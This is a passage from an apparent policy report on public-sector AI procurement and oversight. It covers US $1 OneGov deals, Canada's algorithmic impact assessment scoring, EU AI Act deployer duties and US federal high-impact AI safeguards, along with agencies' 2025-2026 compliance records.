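The effect on competition is mixed. The largest AI companies did compete, undercutting one another down to 25 cents. GSA denies that OneGov restricts choice and tells agencies that they must still obtain quotes and follow the normal ordering rules. But a firm that needs to cover its costs will not beat a price of $1. Ask Sage argued roughly this in its complaint about ChatGPT, saying that an unlimited licence for $1 was out of line with commercial practice and would frustrate competition later. GAO dismissed the complaint without ruling on this argument. GSA has since brought in at least one smaller firm.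 Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported in October that a Maryland company would offer discounted licences and pilots until September 2028.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, worries more about contract renewal. Federal purchasing rules warn against suppliers who bid below cost to win business, because the buyer may have lost its bargaining power by the time the price rises. Tillipman told a webinar that the cheap deals may not cause technical lock-in, where changing suppliers would cost too much or take too long, but that people come to depend on the tools out of habit. Tillipman said that having to delete a personal Claude account full of projects would bring tears. FedScoop also quotes Tillipman's advice to secure good terms while prices are low, because agencies' leverage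 "will not survive renewal".

The first renewals fit this worry only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic still give large discounts, fixed for more than two years, and agencies can choose between several rivals. But agencies that paid almost nothing now pay for every use. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the analyst firm Gartner's view that these costs are hard to predict because suppliers are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. It will take a year or two of bills to see whether the agencies or the suppliers got the better deal.

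Low prices also weaken review, because a budget office will question a $5 million request but not a $1 one. The federal safeguards for high-impact AI depend on how a system is used, so they apply to a $1 chatbot as much as to an expensive system. But someone has to notice a high-impact use for the safeguards to take effect, which is difficult when an agency has given all its staff a general-purpose product.

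According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), Ask Sage, a competitor, claimed that the product versions on offer had not gone through FedRAMP, the federal security check for cloud services, and that agencies could not properly assess the risks without it. GSA's current guidance requires cloud suppliers to have FedRAMP authorisation or to be in the process of obtaining it, so an agency could still start using a service before the check is complete.

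Charging by use may restore some scrutiny as a side effect. GSA now advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. If a report shows that one office used ten times as many tokens as another, a manager might ask why. But the report won't show what the office used them for, such as drafting benefit refusals.

### Reviewing the use instead of the price

The most direct remedy is to require a review whenever someone wants to use AI for a new purpose, whatever the tool costs. Three of the seven cities in the study had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened an IT ticket, and trained staff assessed the request. One city sent anything involving a supplier, including donations, through a central review, a rule that would have covered the Palantir gift in New Orleans.

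To avoid overwhelming staff with reviews, the cities sorted requests by risk. A low-risk tool might get approval by the next day, while a tool that affected people's rights got a longer review. Olivia's spending threshold applies the same idea, but a tool's risk level is a better guide to its actual danger than the amount spent on it.

There is some evidence that reviewing AI purchases works. Rebecca, who led data and analytics in a city whose council had made AI reviews mandatory, asked a supplier for basic information about its model's performance. She refused the purchase when the supplier said this was proprietary. Hana, an IT analyst, told Johnson and colleagues that her city was "pretty confident" of catching AI systems because it had built the review into its central online purchasing system. Rebecca's case shows that a review can stop a purchase if the reviewer has the power to refuse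 it, and Johnson and colleagues recommend giving reviewers that power explicitly. Hana's confidence is weaker evidence because staff can use a free chatbot in a browser without going through the purchasing system. A city could look for tools its review missed by comparing its list of approved tools with its card statements and a sample of its network traffic.

The federal use-case inventory is a larger attempt to track AI by use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the inventories of 11 agencies and found that generative AI uses had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Of the 2024 uses, 159 were still ideas or were being acquired or developed, so an inventory can reveal a use while it is still easy to refuse. But agencies compile the lists themselves, so a use that managers don't know about will not appear. These figures also predate the OneGov AI offers, and a single entry for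 a general chatbot could now cover many different jobs.

Tracking AI features that arrive by update would take a more tedious kind of list, recording which AI features each software product contains, whether they are switched on, and who agreed to that. GSA warns agencies that their existing tools may already contain AI, which suggests that many don't know. The argument for such a list rests on the failures described above, not on a trial of one. The list would go out of date quickly unless suppliers had to announce new features, and a city that spotted an unwanted feature might still be unable to turn it off.

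Pilots need an end date, a small number of users, a measure of success that staff choose beforehand, and someone other than the pilot's sponsor to decide what happens next. In the benefits office, two investigators might try the fraud tool for three months on closed claims only, where a wrong score could not hurt anyone. Access would then stop unless the council or the head of the office approved further use. An end date alone is not enough, because it can be extended. Under OneGov, Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month before the new deal, and Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported that Google had extended its own offer for the second time, until 28 February 2027. Extensions avoid interrupting users' work, but they also let an agency put off deciding whether it wants the tool.

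Unapproved use is the hardest to catch, because a rule that triggers a review depends on the employee to report the use. A ban doesn't address why people turn to these tools, which is that they find them useful. Cheap official access helps because an employee who has an approved chatbot, with agreed terms for the data, has less need of a private account. FedScoop notes that taking the official tools away could push staff back to unsanctioned ones. Employees still need to know which jobs the chatbot is approved for. Federal agencies must have a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, but officials at four of the 12 agencies that GAO studied said such policies were hard to establish because the technology changes so quickly.

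## Impact assessments before adoption in Canada and the European Union

A review that starts with how a system will be used, rather than its price, needs a fixed set of questions, someone who must answer them, and a consequence for bad answers. Canada and the European Union both rely on impact assessments for such reviews. An impact assessment is a documented study, completed before deployment, of a system's purpose, likely effects, risks and safeguards. US federal agencies must also complete one for high-impact AI.

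An assessment can change a decision. Officials who have to write down why they want a system may notice that they have no good reason. A lawyer or an outside expert who reads their answers may object. Some answers can trigger extra safeguards automatically. If the government publishes the answers, journalists and claimants can use them later. Much of this depends on honest answers, because in both Canada and the EU the organisation that wants the system fills in the form.

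### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and binds federal institutions, but not cities. It covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to systems that departments buy as well as those they build, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before such a system goes live.

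The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (the Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments) explains the scoring, which works like this:

1. The department adds up its points on the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, and the maximum is 169.
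2. It adds up its points on the mitigation questions, where the maximum is 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which in whole points means 62 or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

The deduction is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same deduction as a department with none, which is zero.

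### Scoring the fraud tool

Suppose a Canadian federal department, instead of the invented city, wants to buy the fraud tool. The table uses Canada's maximum scores and assumed points for the tool.

| Area | Why the tool might score points | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | It affects poor households, and claimants might try to game it | 13 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built and configured it | 10 | 17 |
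| Algorithm | Staff cannot fully explain a ranking | 11 | 15 |
| Decision | It supports decisions about benefits | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | A false alarm can cost a family its rent money | 30 | 52 |
| Data | It uses personal information from several sources | 33 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **102** | **169** |
| Consultations | The department spoke to colleagues but to few claimants | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | It has good data checks and an appeal process | 56 | 67 |
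| **Mitigation score** | | **60** | **77** |

The mitigation score is 78% of the maximum, just too low for the deduction, so the raw score stays at 102. That is 60% of 169, which puts the tool at level III, high impact.

The department then changes two answers. First, it promises an audit trail that records each time an investigator departs from the ranking, which earns two more mitigation points. The mitigation score rises to 62, or 81%, so the department can deduct 15% from the raw score. That lowers it from 102 to 86.7, which is 51% and still level III. Next, the manager reconsiders whether the effects of a wrong decision are reversible. The original answer was that they are hard to reverse, but the manager reasons that the department can always pay the family back and picks a milder option worth three points less. The raw score is now 99, and the deduction brings it to about 84.2, or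 just under 50%, which makes the tool a level II system with moderate impact.

Neither change alone would have moved the level. The software is the same, and the second answer is debatable at best, since a family that lost its flat while waiting is unlikely to think a late payment reversed the harm. Any scoring system with cut-offs has close cases, but the result here is easier to push across a cut-off because the people who choose the answers also want the software.

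The rule for unknown answers makes the problem worse, because officials who don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't describe, but on the risk questions it makes a system look safer when officials know less about it. The fraud tool has 21 points for its system and algorithm, the areas where a secretive supplier is most likely to withhold information. If missing answers removed 18 of those points, the raw score would fall to 84 and the tool would reach level II without any deduction. Scoring unknown answers as the worst option would give the department a reason to press the supplier for information.

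### What a level requires, and whether it can stop a purchase

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. From level II upwards, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires peer review, an assessment of the system by independent experts. At levels III and IV, people must take part in the process and a person must make the final decision, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which describes the directive as the government amended it in 2023.

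| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Not required | Software may |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Required | Software may |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Required | A person |

For the fraud tool, the drop from level III to level II would change little at first, because investigators decide what to do about each claim anyway. The drop would matter later if the department wanted to suspend payments automatically. The main extra safeguard at level III is human oversight, which Green's evidence suggests people perform badly, so a higher level protects claimants less than its name implies.

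No score on the questionnaire rules out buying a system, so any refusal has to come from a person. Even a system with all 169 points would only be placed at level IV, which has the strictest conditions. The original 2019 directive required approval from the head of the department for level III systems and from the Treasury Board itself, a committee of ministers, for level IV systems.

The deadlines for the assessment are also not tied to the signing of a contract. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what they built. A department that signs a contract between the two will have already spent money when it assesses the actual product. Legal advice has to begin earlier, before the department develops or buys anything, and one topic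 is whether the supplier's trade secrets would prevent the department from testing the product.

### The European fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act lists the areas in which AI systems count as high-risk, rather than scoring each system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some buyers of high-risk systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

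A European benefits office that bought the fraud tool would probably have to write an impact assessment. The office would explain how the ranking fits into its work, how long and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also describe how staff will oversee the tool and what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The office has to consider the supplier's information about the tool, so it can hardly finish the assessment before it has a particular product in mind.

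The duty covers the first use of a system. In similar cases the buyer may rely on an earlier assessment, even one by the supplier, but must update the information when something changes. A supplier's general assessment of a product may contain little information about the buyer's own claimants.

After the assessment, the buyer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The buyer reports them on a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to design. Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval and sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a buyer could describe serious risks, list some measures against them and then use the system.

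Other duties apply to everyone who uses a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough. They must tell people when a listed system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the supplier and the regulator and suspend the system, and this duty to suspend is stricter than anything in Article 27.

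Article 26 also bars a public authority from using a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from an EU database, where suppliers must register most such systems. This gives purchasing officers a simple check to run before signing and suppliers a strong reason to register. But registration shows only that the supplier has filed its information, not that the system ranks claims well. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, a supplier can also conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. It must register that conclusion too, but the buyer would then normally not have to do an assessment.

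### The European dates

None of these duties applies yet. Articles 26 and 27 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a month before that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their regulators. These are the dates as they stand in December 2026:

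| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their area of use, such as public benefits or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date, and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Until the 2030 deadline for the public sector, a system already on the market comes under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. The European Union has made clear that this grace period covers a system's type and model, not only the copies already sold. It appears that a benefits office could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment for another year. Data protection law still requires a separate assessment where the use of personal data is likely to put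 people at risk.

The amendment also lets buyers insert relevant parts of the data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. Under the old wording, the fundamental rights assessment had to complement the data protection assessment. The change will save small public bodies some duplication, but they may also be tempted to treat a harm such as a false accusation of fraud as a data handling problem.

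*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. The paper contrasts this with the Act's rules for suppliers, which are uniform across the EU. If this reading is right, a member state has much more freedom to be strict with its own benefits office than with the company that sells the office its software.

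### What Canada's published assessments reveal

Europe has no record to examine yet, so the evidence comes from Canada. In the tool's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted only one assessment and that the defence department had skipped one. Some years later, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, counted 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 that August, more than five years after the directive began.

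This number seems very low for a national government, but it doesn't prove that departments broke the rules. The directive excludes systems that do not affect decisions about people, as well as many older systems. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada* (Daly, 2023) found that federal bodies used technology in many areas but that it rarely, if ever, displaced human decision-making. However, the directive also covers systems that only support a decision, so Daly's finding explains only part of the low number.

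A list of all the government's AI systems would help to find missing assessments. Canada now has an AI register, but according to the OECD, the current version is an early one that officials compiled from existing sources, including the impact assessments. They also used access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that the assessments alone were an incomplete record of the systems departments were using.

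The assessments that exist contain little explanation. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the assessment of Canada's system for sorting visa applications and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. Ticked boxes are easy to score and compare, but they don't show why an official thought, for example, that an effect was reversible.

Scores can also be surprisingly low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise employment-insurance work show a raw score of 30, which puts the system at level I. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire. At level I, the system needed no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The score may well be fair, since officers still recalculate claims when a client asks about a file. But the system's job is fairly similar to that of the fraud tool,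 which would be rated level II or III.

Late publication of the assessments was a known problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed the timing of their release among the challenges, along with peer review. In response, the government amended the directive in 2023 to require departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review's findings before launching a system.

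It is hard to find a case in which a Canadian assessment led a department to drop a system, because the published record would rarely include one. Departments must release the final results before a system goes into production, so a department that abandons its plan after a worrying assessment does not have to release them. People outside government therefore cannot tell whether the assessments stop any bad projects. Canada could fix this with little effort by requiring departments to publish a short notice explaining why they dropped a project after assessing it.

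### Whether outsiders can keep it from becoming paperwork

Critics fear that an assessment by the organisation that wants the system will become a formality, and the evidence so far gives them a fair amount of support. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process, like similar ones in Dubai and Ghana, relies on self-assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register, concludes that the effect of impact assessments depends on an institution's incentives and how it conducts the assessments. The usual remedies are to bring in outside reviewers, publish the results and involve the public.

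Canada's peer review is the clearest example of outside review. It brings in experts who didn't build the system, and since 2023 the public can read their findings. But the department selects the reviewers, and a manager who wants to launch quickly is unlikely to choose the most critical ones. Level I systems get no peer review. The department's own answers set the level, so if they wrongly place a system at level I, no outsider checks them. Checking a few randomly chosen level I assessments each year could help catch scores that are too low.

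The Canadian government has also considered more central supervision. Proposals in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* would have the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and departments send the Secretariat a summary of their compliance before a system goes live. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. Current guidance tells departments to approve and update their assessments. A named official's approval helps with the tracing condition, provided the official has read the answers and is free to refuse.

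Canada requires much more public disclosure than the EU. Canadian departments must publish the full results of their assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a European public authority files only a summary of its findings in the EU database. For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the entry omits the summary and goes into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. According to the World Privacy Forum, nearly half of Canada's published assessments came from its immigration department. EU rules would keep all of those from the public. Outsiders were able to show how little Canada's visa-triage assessment explained because the department had to publish it.

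Public participation is the weakest part of these assessments. Canada's four questions about consultation are worth ten of the 77 mitigation points, and some of that consultation can be with other officials. A department that consulted nobody could still score 67 points, or 87%, and claim the full deduction. In Europe, Article 27 does not include consultation with affected people in the required contents of an assessment. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 that the Act identifies, and they draw particular attention to vulnerable people and those who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. An official may easily miss such effects, but a claimant who shares a bank account with a disabled parent could probably explain quickly why a fraud detection tool would flag her.

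Consultation can fail too, if officials collect comments after choosing a supplier and then do nothing with them. The surveillance rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, avoid this because councillors hear objections while they can still refuse approval.

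## United States federal rules on high-impact AI

US federal agencies must apply seven safeguards, called the minimum practices, to any high-impact AI or stop using it. In Canada, by contrast, a department can go ahead under stricter conditions even with the worst assessment score. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets out the US rule. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It replaced M-24-10, a 2024 OMB memo from the Biden administration titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier memo had required minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

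M-25-21 covers AI that an agency builds, buys or simply uses. It is also meant to speed up adoption. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, a senior official who both promotes AI and oversees the safeguards.

### Whether the fraud tool is high-impact

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants the fraud tool that the invented city was considering. The tool is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's civil rights, privacy, health or access to government services. The memo does not define "principal basis". A tool that suspended payments by itself would clearly qualify. But here investigators look into each claim, so the agency's manager could argue that the agency cuts benefits because of their findings, not the score. A claimant could reply that the score is the main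 reason anyone opened her file, and that a fraud investigation itself significantly affects her privacy.

The claimant seems to have the better argument. Under the memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memo also uses the phrase "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one.

The memo then lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and decisions about federal employment. The fraud tool falls under the public benefits category, which includes "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services".

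An official can still decide that a listed use is not high-impact. The official must put the reasons in writing and notify the chief AI officer, but does not need that officer's approval. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision at any time, OMB can ask to see it, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

The presumption, though, covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories. This leaves a gap, because an official who reads the wording literally and thinks the fraud tool is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied and that there was nothing to write down.

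### From the first test to the signature

If the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment, even if the supplier refuses to show its code, model or training data. In that case, the agency must query the tool and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and get the results back.

For example, the agency could run 2,000 old claims through the tool. Suppose 300 of them were fraudulent, and the tool marks 400 as high risk, 180 of them correctly. A random pick of 400 would have found about 60 frauds, so the tool is useful. But the other 220 claims it marked came from honest households. The memo sets no pass mark, so someone at the agency has to decide whether 220 is too many. The agency could also submit the same claim twice, changing only the surname or the number of recent moves, and check whether the score changes. If the supplier runs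 the test, the agency should not reveal which old claims were fraudulent, because the supplier could tune the product to those answers.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment before it deploys the tool. The assessment has seven parts:

1. **Purpose and benefit.** The agency compares the tool with its existing process, so it would have to ask whether the ranking finds more fraud than the investigators' own judgement does.
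2. **Data and model.** It summarises the data behind the tool and explains why they suit this job. If they include information about groups that discrimination law protects, it describes that too.
3. **Possible effects.** It considers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both if it uses AI and if it does not, and plans how to reduce any harm.
4. **Reassessment.** It sets dates for repeating the assessment and procedures for doing so after a major change, such as a new version of the model.
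5. **Costs.** It lists direct costs and any expected savings.
6. **Independent review.** Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system looks for problems and gaps in the assessment.
7. **Risk acceptance.** An official signs to accept the risk.

The third part is useful because it makes the agency consider doing without AI. The sixth is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer works for the same agency. Since an outside company developed the fraud tool, even a colleague who helped choose it might qualify as independent. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs, but the memo does not give the reviewer a veto.

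Vought tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the results. For the fraud tool, that person is probably the benefits manager. This helps with the tracing condition because she knows the work and has accepted responsibility for the consequences in writing, but she is also the person who wanted the tool.

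The five remaining practices mostly concern what happens after launch. The agency must monitor the tool for harm and declining performance, train the investigators to use it, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an existing appeals process is enough. It must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell claimants that software scored them, so a family may not know there is a score to challenge. The EU's rules will require this notice for systems that help to make decisions about people.

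### Ways around the safeguards

An agency can lawfully use the fraud tool without all seven practices in three ways.

| Route | Who decides | What justifies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the tool is not high-impact | An official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | A public summary; OMB can ask for details |
| Waiver of one or more practices | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The practice would increase overall risk, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | A report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a yearly renewal |
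| Pilot | The chief AI officer certifies it | The trial is limited in scale and duration | Central tracking, and the minimum practices where practicable |

Pilots should also let people opt in or out when possible. This choice makes sense for a chatbot but not for a fraud-detection tool, because people committing fraud would be among the most likely to opt out.

An agency can most easily avoid all seven practices by finding that the tool is not high-impact. That finding takes one official and a written notice, and it needs no yearly renewal. A waiver needs a risk assessment of the specific system and the chief AI officer's own decision, and it may excuse the agency from only one practice. So an agency that cannot finish its independent review on time has a good reason to reconsider the label before it asks for a waiver.

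Agencies seem to avoid waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agencies' plans for complying with the memo. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. In April 2026, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver is odd because the department had also labelled the tool not high-impact, and such tools don't need one.

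If a high-impact use does not comply and none of these routes covers it, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI. The benefits program could continue, because the investigators could go back to choosing claims themselves if the agency still employs them. The agency first judges its own compliance. OMB can ask for proof, but the memo specifies no penalty for noncompliance.

Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The Department of Defense must apply the practices to its other high-impact AI, but it does not have to list individual uses in a public inventory, so outsiders have little to check. The memo does not apply to states or cities.

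Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI under the memo. An agency could replace the fraud tool with a hand-written list of warning signs and would not have to apply any of these safeguards, even if using the list led it to accuse just as many honest families. The administration recently switched from "AI" to "super intelligence", but this does not change what the memo covers because the legal definitions remain the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably could not sue merely because an agency had skipped the impact assessment.

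### What agencies reported for 2025

The main public evidence on compliance is the use-case inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list AI uses they were planning, trying out or operating, and those they had recently retired. Agencies may report 20 common uses, such as summarising meetings or drafting documents, collectively unless the use is high-impact. They may withhold some entries for legal reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment.

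The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports growth of 105% from 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. The higher figure starts from 1,757 uses, the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) on 17 December 2024. That was one day after the deadline, when 37 agencies had reported and OMB was still adding updates.

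Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a later version of the 2024 list. It counted 351 uses that affected rights or safety (16.5% of all uses), which implies a total of about 2,130. Growth from that base is about 70%, so the lower figure is correct.

Even 70% overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to list research and development. Without NASA in either year, the number of entries grew by about 51%.

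Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses (12.3%) high-impact, down from 16.5% the year before, although the number of uses rose. NASA's long list of research projects accounts for part of the fall, since only one of NASA's uses was high-impact. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for those that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency decided were not.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent online register built from OMB's data, groups agencies' reports on each safeguard. The percentages below are shares of all 445 high-impact uses.

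| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 10.1% | 18.4% | – | 71.5% |
| Impact assessment | 8.3% | 20.4% | – | 71.2% |
| Independent review | 8.3% | 20.2% | – | 71.5% |
| Ongoing monitoring | 9.0% | 19.6% | – | 71.5% |
| Staff training | 10.1% | 18.4% | – | 71.5% |
| Fail-safe | 8.3% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 71.2% |
| Appeal process | 3.6% | 17.5% | 7.6% | 71.2% |
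| Public or user feedback | 10.6% | 18.2% | – | 71.2% |

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* stresses that a blank does not mean "no". The agency may have done the work without reporting it. Many blanks don't break the reporting rules, because OMB required these answers only for high-impact uses in full operation, and the 445 include plans and pilots. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for instance, listed 215 high-impact uses but had only 90 in operation in April 2026.

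Brookings looked only at high-impact uses in operation, which is a fairer measure, and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information. That result is still bad, but it counts a use missing one answer the same as one missing all of them. Some agencies also filled in blanks later on their own websites.

The answers agencies did give are not very reassuring either. Only 16 of the 445 uses had an established appeal process. If an agency listed "testing before deployment" as "in progress" for a system already in operation, it deployed that system too early.

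Agencies' self-reported AI inventories have been unreliable for years. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that fifteen agencies add required information to their inventories and align the data with the guidance.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the replies and the agencies' revised inventories, which varied widely.

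The VA did the most visible work, filling in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to the planning stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

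Other agencies were less consistent. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring rules unfinished. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for its other two. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to stop any uses, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not verify this claim.

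Some agencies removed the high-impact label from AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did so for an AI records system, and the Department of Energy did so for its only high-impact uses in operation, two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be correct. Few people would call an office assistant a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, though an employee could use one for such a decision.

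The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. The missing updates matter most for Justice and Homeland Security, which have more high-impact uses than any department except the VA. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them from a database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

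### Uses that lost the label

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 447 AI uses, more than any other agency, and labelled two high-impact. The year before, it had put four uses in the higher-risk categories that applied then. None of the four kept a higher-risk label, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, although it is unclear whether one of them is still on the list.

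One of the four tools helps staff find information about the parents of children whom the government has separated from their families. HHS explained that the tool only extracts data from official notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. Another was meant to sort through reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. According to the 2024 entry, it would recommend which reports staff should handle first. A similar 2025 entry lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS did remove the ranking function, it may have been right to remove the label too.

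The other two tools concern scholarship and job-site applications in nursing and other health professions. One would use generative AI to read applicants' essays and do the first round of scoring. HHS had not deployed either tool and did not list them as presumed high-impact, although a first round of scoring seems very much like a principal basis for deciding who gets the funding.

Homeland Security published its revised inventory in July 2026, three months late. It had filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but it had also changed several entries, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) went through:

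- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity service for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information that it had already published.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot. It gave no reason for this either, and deleted every safeguard field. All of them had read "in progress".
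- The department removed the label from a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, explaining that the database works as an advanced search function.
- The Transportation Security Administration added the label to a screening tool called Answer Engine and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable.
- ICE retired two high-impact tools. One had been scoring immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other screened job applicants' résumés.

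Moving a tool that has run for months back to a pilot looks like a way to avoid the safeguards. It may also break the memo's requirement that pilots be limited in scale and duration. The retirements are more encouraging, but the department didn't explain them, so they may be unrelated to the deadline.

These cases drew attention because they were odd, so they may not be typical. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a higher-risk label in 2024, 175 (about 85%) kept it and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained the label. Nine of the 32 downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including a tool that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

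### Later disputes over "principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most AI used in hiring, including AI that evaluates applicants, is not high-impact. OPM accepts that employment decisions are among the categories presumed to be high-impact. But it reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, that review becomes the justification for the decision. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM's chief information officer says agencies had been "overly cautious".

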